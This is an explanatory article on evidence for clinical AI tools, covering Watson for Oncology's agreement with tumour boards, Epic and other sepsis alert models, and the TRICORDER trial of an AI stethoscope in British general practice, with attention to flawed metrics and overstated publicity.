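IBM replied that the report was neither accurate nor timely. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, quotes IBM as saying that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products, that these had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, and that it had released 11 software updates in a year. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the slides showed how thoroughly the partners tested the system, and that the treating doctor always made the decision. Nobody reported that Watson had harmed a patient, which is somewhat reassuring, but no study was counting such harms, and doctors who ignored bad advice would have prevented them.

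### Agreement with tumour boards

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a patient's treatment. To test Watson, researchers usually entered the details of patients whom a board had already discussed and measured the concordance rate, which is the share of cases in which Watson's recommendation matched the board's decision.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 such studies of Watson. Some compared it with ordinary clinical practice instead of a board's decision. The table shows a selection.

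| Country | Cancer | Patients | Match with "recommended" | Match with "recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| China | Colorectal | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 322 | 73% | 87% |
| China | Stomach | 235 | 43% | 55% |

In one study of 362 Chinese patients, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer, 81% for lung cancer, 64% for breast cancer and 12% for stomach cancer, although only 24 patients had ovarian cancer and 42 had stomach cancer. At Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

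The agreement rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled seven studies that reported every category of agreement, with 1,738 patients in total. The board's choice was among Watson's recommended treatments for 55% of patients and among those for consideration for another 29%, a combined 84%. For a further 10%, the board chose a treatment that Watson advised against, and for 6% it chose one that Watson did not offer. The more options a system lists as acceptable, the easier it is to match, so the 84% rate is weak evidence of how well Watson ranked treatments.

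### Why agreement does not show better care

Suppose Watson agrees with a tumour board on 93 patients out of 100. Those 93 would get the same treatment without Watson, so it cannot improve their health. Any improvement has to come from the other seven, and the 93% concordance rate does not measure whether Watson or the board was right about them. If Watson agreed with the board on all 100 patients, it would not change any of the board's decisions, though it might speed them up.

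A better argument for Watson was that it could bring expert decisions to places without experts. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India said that for every case his tumour board discussed, it had no time for five others. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, generalists followed Watson's suggestions almost every time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Wu and colleagues also describe a small American study in which breast cancer specialists chose the option Watson recommended 81% of the time, with or without its help. For oncologists who specialised in blood cancers, the share rose from 61% without Watson to 89% with it. Watson evidently could change the decisions of less specialised doctors, but whether their patients benefited depends on the quality of its recommendations, which the study did not test.

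Disagreement also does not show that Watson was wrong, because some of it was due to cost and drug availability. In a Chinese study of 102 patients with metastatic breast cancer, Watson's recommendations matched the board's in 27.5% of cases. About 40% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drug that China had not yet approved. In South Korea, Watson's most frequent recommendation for breast cancer was a treatment that the national insurance system did not cover.

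Agreement could also fall without any change in Watson. In South Korea, Watson's recommendations matched the board's for 64.2% of patients with metastatic colorectal cancer until the national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs. Doctors then switched to these drugs while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and agreement dropped to 20.3%.

Medical opinion differed between countries as well. The Danish doctors thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies. In Thailand, Bumrungrad International Hospital used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and IBM let hospitals add their own treatments. But the manager of the Thai programme said his doctors saw little point in teaching Watson their own guidelines only to have it repeat them.

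Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, found that Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed was of patients whose cancer had spread there. Watson could not provide a reason for the recommendation.

### Studies of survival

Wu and colleagues found three studies, all Chinese, that compared survival. In each, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found the largest difference, among 235 patients with stomach cancer. Those whose treatment matched survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others (hazard ratio 0.31).

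An effect that large is suspicious. Across the Watson studies, agreement was often lower for patients who were older, frailer or at an advanced stage, and these patients die sooner whatever their treatment. Patients who could not afford or tolerate the standard drugs were also in the group without a match. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but they cannot have measured all of them. The studies also did not compare hospitals or patients with and without Watson. At most, they suggest that patients who receive standard treatment do better.

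A randomised trial could have settled the question by giving Watson to some tumour boards or oncologists and not to others. In 2017 Norden rejected the idea that IBM should have run one before selling Watson, arguing that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. But patients without Watson still had doctors and effective treatments, so any gain was likely to be modest, and trials are needed to detect modest gains. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, gave a commercial reason for not running a trial, saying that a finding of only marginal benefit would have been "really bad news" for IBM.

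### Withdrawal and sale

By 2018, more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM had spent heavily on Watson Health, including $2.6 billion in 2016 on the health data company Truven. The business still brought in nearly $1 billion a year but made no profit. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

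The review by Wu and colleagues, published in July 2026, also covers simpler programs that follow the steps of a clinical guideline. In seven of eight studies, these agreed with tumour boards or guidelines in 81% to 99% of cases. Several were developed in the country where researchers tested them, such as OncoDoc2 in France and Oncoguide in the Netherlands, which probably helped because local doctors were already following similar rules. When French hospitals introduced OncoDoc2 for breast cancer, the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79% to 93%. This is a process outcome from a before-and-after study, but it does measure a change in what doctors did.

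Researchers have since begun to test chatbots as they tested Watson, by measuring agreement with doctors. The review includes 15 such studies, eight of them with 20 patients or fewer.

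## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Like Watson for Oncology, the most widely used sepsis alert reached hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers had tested it. Epic included it in the health-records software that these hospitals already used. The alert was easier to check than Watson because doctors can usually tell afterwards whether a patient had sepsis, whereas nobody could tell whether a cancer patient would have done better on another of Watson's treatments.

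### Why an early warning should help

In sepsis, the body's abnormal response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, and about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and speed seems to matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which mortality rose by 4% for each hour of delay. Much of that research is observational, and patients treated late often differ from those treated early, so delay may explain only part of the rise.

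Early sepsis is hard to recognise. Fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count occur in many other illnesses, and doctors have to decide which patients can go home with antibiotics and which need intensive care. An alert can help if it reaches staff before they suspect sepsis and while there is still time to act.

Sepsis alert software calculates a risk score from data in the patient's health record, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and existing illnesses. Epic's software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. In the emergency departments of the University of California San Diego, nurses see the alert and the main reasons for the score when they open the patient's record. They can respond that there is no sign of infection, that treatment has already begun,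 or that they will tell a doctor immediately. The software then sends no further alerts about that patient for 8 or 12 hours. False alarms take up staff time and can lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each item in the record and adds up the results. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hospitals could not easily check this figure because the model was proprietary.

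Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they used, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The table converts these counts to a hospital with 1,000 stays.

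| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The alert's sensitivity was 33% (22 of 66 patients with sepsis), and its positive predictive value was 12% (22 of 181 flagged patients). Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert was not reassuring, since 5% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

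Doctors had already treated most of the correctly flagged patients in good time, so even the figure of 22 correct alerts per 1,000 stays overstates the model's usefulness. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, which is about five per 1,000 stays, or one alert in 38.

### How to define and time sepsis

Epic replied that hospitals could set a higher threshold, which it said would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases, and an AUROC of 0.63 reflects weak performance across all thresholds.

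Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from hospital billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed about the onset and timing of sepsis. But he objected that billing practices vary between hospitals, and that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

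Singh's definition suits the purpose of an alert better, because a warning that arrives after the doctor has acted cannot speed up treatment. In 2024 another Michigan team measured how much this timing matters by calculating the AUROC of the Epic model's scores for 77,000 adults in the same hospital system, first for the whole stay and then for earlier parts of it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results.

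| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The last figure is hardly better than chance. Doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect a serious infection. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them for sepsis could raise the patient's score, and the model would appear to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Jenna Wiens, who helped lead the study, suspects that some of the data reflect clinicians' suspicions in this way, perhaps unintentionally.

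The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine hospitals in one network. Accuracy was lower where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because very ill patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis.

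*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, which also forecast readmissions and missed appointments. Only three of the studies, covering 11 sites, dealt with sepsis. Their pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the range Epic reported. This estimate rests mostly on one study of nine hospitals, which supplied 87% of the patients, and the other two studies both took place at the University of Michigan.

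Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that independent researchers had since validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. The reply is fair for the current model, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

### The second version

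Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) published the validation that Epic cited, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They collected scores from 227,091 encounters in the months after four health systems switched to the new version. To compare the systems, they chose a score threshold for each that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

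| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Threshold score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

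The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis). Epic had therefore corrected the first version's most serious fault.

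False alarms were still common. In every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the new version would flag about 25 of the 41 patients with sepsis and raise about 163 false alarms. The 2021 test produced nearly the same numbers, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. The threshold that caught 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than expected.

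Wong, Currey and colleagues also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against using these patients' early scores. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the new version caught only about 42% of all cases there. The criteria also required doctors to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as cases, although an alert could help them most.

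Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in and around Boston, which had trained it on about 250,000 of their own encounters. In 2024, the software scored another 198,494 encounters without showing staff the scores, so the alerts could not influence which patients doctors treated for sepsis. The researchers compared three official definitions of sepsis.

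| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The same scores for the same patients gave quite different results under different sepsis definitions, and the number of cases varied more than twofold. SEP-1 had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was low because the fewest patients met its definition. With the Sepsis-3 definition and the best-balanced threshold, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of encounters. The PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores few patients reached. For Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when the researchers used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they used only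 scores from before the first lactate test. Some of the second version's accuracy may therefore still come from clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

Neither study measured whether patients did better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, reports better outcomes after clinicians at one health system began seeing scores from Epic's model. It covers 101,138 encounters, from about 14 months before the change and four months after it. Based on the earlier patients, the researchers predicted that 1.82% of later inpatients would die without the model; 1.21% actually died.

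The one-third drop in deaths among all inpatients is probably too large for the alert to have caused. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of their deaths. The four months after the launch ran from late August to late December, while the earlier period included a full winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. Sepsis was also less common after the launch, and doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics than predicted, which suggests that the later patients were less ill in ways the prediction did not capture.

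An earlier before-and-after study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because its researchers identified patients from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis.

### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which is the subject of one of the best-known claims of lives saved. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at five hospitals over two years. The system screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts, most within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. The system's sensitivity was 82%. Clinicians at one hospital had asked for the software to wait for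 a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, which makes false alarms less likely but shortens the warning.

The university's announcement, published on Medical Xpress as *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022), began by claiming that patients were "20% less likely to die of sepsis because" of the new system. The figure comes from a five-hospital study by Adams and colleagues, who reported in *Nature Medicine* (2022) that in-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms, or 3.3 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between patients. At least one 2026 summary wrongly attributes the 18.7% to a later deployment at the Cleveland Clinic.

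Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis, all of whom had an alert, from the 590,736 patients the system monitored. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert no clinician confirmed in that time. The 18.7% is therefore the difference between a fast and a slow response to an alert. It does not measure how many deaths the software prevented, because the analysis included no patients treated without it.

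The two could be very different, because staff confirm obvious cases quickly and would probably have treated them quickly without the software. The researchers adjusted for severity of illness and other recorded differences, but could not fully adjust for how obvious each case was. If clinicians attended first to the sickest patients, bias could also make a fast response look less useful than it is.

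The study suggests that alerts help more when staff respond to them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients got antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff responded promptly. That comparison has the same weakness.

### COMPOSER

The University of California San Diego introduced COMPOSER, a sepsis alert that uses a neural network, in its two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's data look unlike its training data, the software makes no prediction, to avoid a possible false alarm. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They used the earlier trend, the season, and the number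 and characteristics of the patients to estimate what would have happened without the alert.

| | Before launch | Expected without the alert | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all recommended early steps | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The reported 17% fall in deaths is the difference between the 11.4% death rate expected without the alert and the 9.5% recorded with it, which the researchers translate into 22 lives saved. Compared with the 10.3% recorded before the launch, the fall is about nine lives, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. More than half of the claimed benefit therefore depends on the estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. That estimate is plausible, because the 145 days after the launch included most of a winter. But that is a short period from which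 to judge it, and the confidence interval for the expected rate ran from 9.8% to 13.0%.

The fall in deaths was statistically significant at one of the two hospitals, which mainly serves poorer patients, but not at the other. The researchers had no comparison group from the same months because both departments used the software. They also trained nurses and gave them regular feedback, which may have helped regardless of the model. Patients in the two periods had similar severity scores, which counts against the idea that deaths fell only because staff were diagnosing milder cases. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure harm from unnecessary antibiotics in patients without sepsis.

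Other evaluations also found mixed results. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at another health system and found an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, so some models do stay accurate at new sites. They did not report patient outcomes. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluated a commercial alert at two children's emergency departments and found it less accurate than the vendor had stated. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

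### Randomised trials and deaths

Researchers have run few randomised trials of AI sepsis alerts, all of them small. The earliest, published in 2017, involved 142 patients on American wards and in intensive care. Fewer patients died in the group with the alert, but in a trial that small, a few more or fewer deaths can change the result.

Taj and colleagues describe a trial in one American emergency department that randomly assigned 598 patients with sepsis to two groups. In one group, staff saw a warning from the first version of Epic's model and a pharmacist received an automatic message. Those patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Epic (2021) publicised what appears to be the same trial as evidence of faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The result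 counts in favour of a model that did poorly in Michigan. It may have worked better here because the pharmacists could act on the message straight away. However, the trial tested the warning and the pharmacists together, so it cannot show how much the model contributed.

Researchers in Thailand randomised shifts in a single emergency department to run with or without an AI alert. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60% without it. Taj and colleagues searched for trials up to May 2026 and found no randomised trial of an AI sepsis alert with mortality as its main outcome, though they did not cover trials confined to intensive care. Neither the Thai trial nor the American trial with pharmacists reported fewer deaths.

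Both were much too small to show whether alerts reduce deaths. If an alert reduced deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, as the San Diego researchers estimated for COMPOSER, a trial would need about 4,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many.

The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a system without machine learning. Arabi and colleagues tested it in a stepped-wedge trial of 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi Arabian hospitals, published in *JAMA* in December 2024. The alert used a simple rule called qSOFA, which flags patients with at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The trial ran from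 2019 to 2021, overlapping the Covid-19 pandemic, and more wards had the alert in the later months, so the result depends partly on how well the analysis adjusted for changes over time.

The Saudi result makes it more plausible that AI alerts also prevent deaths, since they are meant to reduce the same delays in treatment. It is still unknown whether a learned model prevents more deaths than a simple rule, because the trials of AI alerts compared them with usual care and were too small to measure an effect on mortality.

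## AI stethoscopes in British general practice

TRICORDER tested an AI stethoscope in British general practices with 1.5 million registered patients. It was larger than the trials of AI sepsis alerts, which were too small to measure an effect on deaths. General practitioners (GPs) who received the device diagnosed no more heart failure than GPs who did not. Five months before those results appeared in *The Lancet*, the press had reported that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. Both findings came from the same trial but used different comparisons.

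### The device

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump blood around the body properly. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, more than a million people in Britain have it, and in over 70% of cases doctors diagnose it only after an emergency hospital admission. Its symptoms, such as breathlessness and tiredness, have many other causes. A GP who suspects it orders a blood test for a hormone that rises in heart failure, and a high result leads to a heart scan.

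The Eko DUO, made by the Californian company Eko Health, is a chest piece the size of a playing card that also works as an ordinary stethoscope. The GP holds it near the top of the breastbone for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and a single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), taken from one angle instead of the usual twelve. An app on the GP's phone sends the recording to remote servers, where three algorithms each give a yes or no for one condition: a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) or heart valve disease.

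### Claims before the trial

Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, tested the heart failure algorithm on 1,050 patients attending London clinics and hospitals for heart scans, which showed a weak heart in 105 of them. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 69.5% using a recording from the best single position on the chest. Combining recordings from two positions in a further statistical model raised these to 91.9% and 80.2%, but that sensitivity was based on only about 40 patients with weak hearts.

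Imperial College London, whose researchers led the study, publicised the higher pair of figures. Its announcement, Evans's *Artificial Intelligence tool could help GPs diagnose heart failure*, quoted Patrik Bachtiger on the tool's "super-human capability". The cardiologist Nicholas Peters called it a "game-changer" that GPs could use "in a way that fits how they examine patients". GPs in the later trial recorded at the single position, so the lower figures were the relevant ones.

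At the trial's launch, the researchers said the device could save £2,400 per patient by avoiding emergency visits (O'Hare, in *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*). In August 2024, NHS Digital's *TRICORDER case study* projected savings of £100 million from using it across the National Health Service (NHS). By June 2025, a second page was headlined *AI stethoscope revolutionises heart failure diagnosis*, although the researchers had not yet presented any results.

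### How the trial worked

The researchers randomised whole practices because the NHS standardises its clinical, financial and information governance processes at that level. Between October 2023 and May 2024 they assigned 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients to receive stethoscopes, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to carry on as usual. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), describes one training session per practice, a stethoscope in each consulting room and a local guideline on how to act on the results. GPs decided when to use the device. Public and charitable funders paid for the trial, and Eko Health had no part in its design or analysis.

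The main outcome was the number of new heart failure diagnoses over 12 months, taken from the codes doctors enter in routine NHS records. Practices therefore did not have to fill in trial forms, and the count covered every registered patient, including the great majority who were never examined with the device. The researchers also compared how many diagnoses came through hospital admission and how many through the community. They had to count all types of heart failure because the codes rarely specify the type. The algorithm detects only the type with a weak pumping action, about half of cases, so even perfect use would have left many of the counted diagnoses unaffected.

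### Two analyses of the same trial

Doctors newly diagnosed heart failure in 1,342 patients at practices with the AI stethoscope and 1,984 at practices without it, according to Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*. These counts are not directly comparable because the second group had more patients. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, including a rate ratio of 0.94 in the intention-to-treat analysis. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 22% rise in diagnoses, and the confidence interval excludes any rise above 2%. Diagnoses also did not shift from hospital to the community, and the predicted saving of £2,400 per patient depended on that shift.

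The researchers also compared patients whom GPs had examined with the device to similar patients at the control practices. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley gives the ratios from this comparison in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports the practice-wide results for the other two conditions.

| New diagnoses | Practices given the device, against other practices | Patients examined with it, against similar patients |
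|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | no significant rise | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | no significant rise | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

The first column compares randomised groups. The second compares patients whom GPs chose to examine with the AI stethoscope with matched controls. Examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease. Matching can correct for these differences because they are in the records, but it is much harder to correct for a GP's reason for listening to someone's heart. A breathless patient with swollen ankles is likely to get a blood test for heart failure whichever stethoscope the GP uses. The control patients had each seen a clinician in person at least once, but Lumley points out that they had not necessarily been examined with any stethoscope, so some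 may have come about something unrelated, such as a sore knee. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records, leaving a smaller and possibly unrepresentative group.

### Could so few examinations have changed the result?

In these practices, 972 clinicians used the device for 12,725 examinations, an average of about 13 each. At most 1.8% of registered patients were examined with it. An effect limited to so few people will look small across a whole practice, but how small depends on how ill those people were. The table is based on the practices' rate of heart failure diagnosis, 1.9 per 1,000 patients, and on the assumption that the device multiplied that rate by 2.33 among the people examined.

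| Risk of examined patients | Diagnoses without the device | Diagnoses with it | Rise across all the practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the average patient | 24 | 57 | 2% |
| Three times the average | 73 | 170 | 7% |
| Ten times the average | 243 | 566 | 24% |

GPs were using the device on older people with symptoms, whose risk was probably several times the average. A true doubling of diagnoses among them should have raised the practice-wide rate by more than the 2% that the confidence interval allows. The trial could easily have missed the benefit if these patients had been at average risk. Some examinations took place late in the year, and the resulting diagnoses may have come after the count ended, so the mismatch is not conclusive. But it suggests that much of the 2.33 ratio reflects which patients GPs picked, and that low use only partly explains the null result.

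When planning the study, the researchers assumed that each practice would examine at least 60 eligible patients a year, and the average was 133. But five practices made 35% of all the recordings, according to *From AI hype to measurable clinical impact* (2026), the publisher Elsevier's account of a meeting of healthcare leaders. The other 91 practices would then have averaged about 90 each.

After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it only rarely. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the lead researchers, told Medcalf that the device added steps to a consultation and did not connect well with patients' electronic records. Clinicians had to install the app on their own phones and pair them with the stethoscopes. The prediction that the device would fit the way GPs examine patients had come from a study in which 15 trained operators, not GPs in ordinary surgeries, made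 the recordings.

### False alarms

Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. The PPV was about one in three, which is higher than for most of the sepsis alerts and close to what the earlier study's results imply. If one patient in ten has a weak heart, the single-position figures give a PPV of 24%, and the advertised sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 80% give 34%.

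A GP might reasonably accept two false alarms for each true one, because the follow-up blood test is cheap and a missed case of heart failure is dangerous. But false alarms also cause worry and use up appointments. The researchers advised against using the device for routine checks on healthy people, among whom heart failure is rarer and the PPV would therefore be lower.

Missed cases may be the larger concern. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on Lumley's article, noted that the *Lancet* paper reports that the device has a sensitivity of only 20% to 40% and a specificity above 90%. He could not find how the researchers had established which patients were really ill. If they relied on coded diagnoses, the low sensitivity may partly reflect patients with a type of heart failure that the algorithm is not designed to detect.

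### What the press reported

The researchers presented the trial at a cardiology congress in Madrid in August 2025. The British Heart Foundation, which helped fund it, reported the ratios of 2.33, 3.45 and 1.92, the fall in use and the false alarms, but not the practice-wide result. In *AI stethoscope could detect major heart conditions in seconds*, the BBC left out the practice-wide result, the fall in use and the false alarms, and wrote that people with heart failure were 2.33 times more likely to have it detected. The trial did not measure this, because nobody knew which of the unexamined patients had undiagnosed heart failure. Eko Health (2025) announced a "historic leap", and its chief executive spoke of "saving lives today", although all the company's figures were for diagnoses.

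Some coverage was more critical. Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, reported the false alarms directly under the headline. Landymore, in *Scientists Boast That Their AI-Powered Stethoscope Only Fails Two-Thirds of the Time*, overstated the device's failures by treating the share of alarms that were false as its error rate. If one patient in ten were ill, the single-position figures from 2022 imply that the device would misclassify about 29% of patients.

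The trial had finished by August, so, as Lumley observes, only the choice of analysis changed between the congress and the paper. Kelshiker and colleagues put the intention-to-treat result first in the *Lancet* abstract and concluded that introducing the device "did not significantly increase detection of heart failure". The publicity in early 2026 was more positive. Imperial and *The Lancet* both used a headline saying that the stethoscopes "show promise", though Medcalf's article under it gave the null result. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) opened with the doubled rate of diagnosis and gave the null result further down. NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases* reported that introducing the technology to doctors had led to faster and more frequent detection, contrary to the main finding.

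Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) omitted the null result. In it, Peters said the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes", although his trial had found no improvement at that level.

### Did the device work?

The researchers believe the device worked but its introduction into practices failed. Bachtiger told Medcalf that such tools can support earlier detection "only if they are used and properly integrated into everyday clinical workflows". Some outside evidence supports this. The heart failure algorithm tested in 2022 is a version of the Mayo Clinic's ECG model, which was used in the earlier American trial with 120 primary care teams. The original model read standard 12-lead ECGs, so clinicians did not need to adopt a new instrument, and the odds of a new diagnosis of a weak heart were 32% higher with it (95% confidence interval 1% to 61%).

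The evidence for the valve algorithm is more limited. Hinze describes a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over in which an AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3% for the heart sounds of valve disease, against 46.2% for an ordinary one. Only 13 patients had such sounds, so the AI stethoscope detected 12 cases and the ordinary one detected six. Trained study staff, not GPs, used the device, and several of the researchers were current or former employees of its manufacturer.

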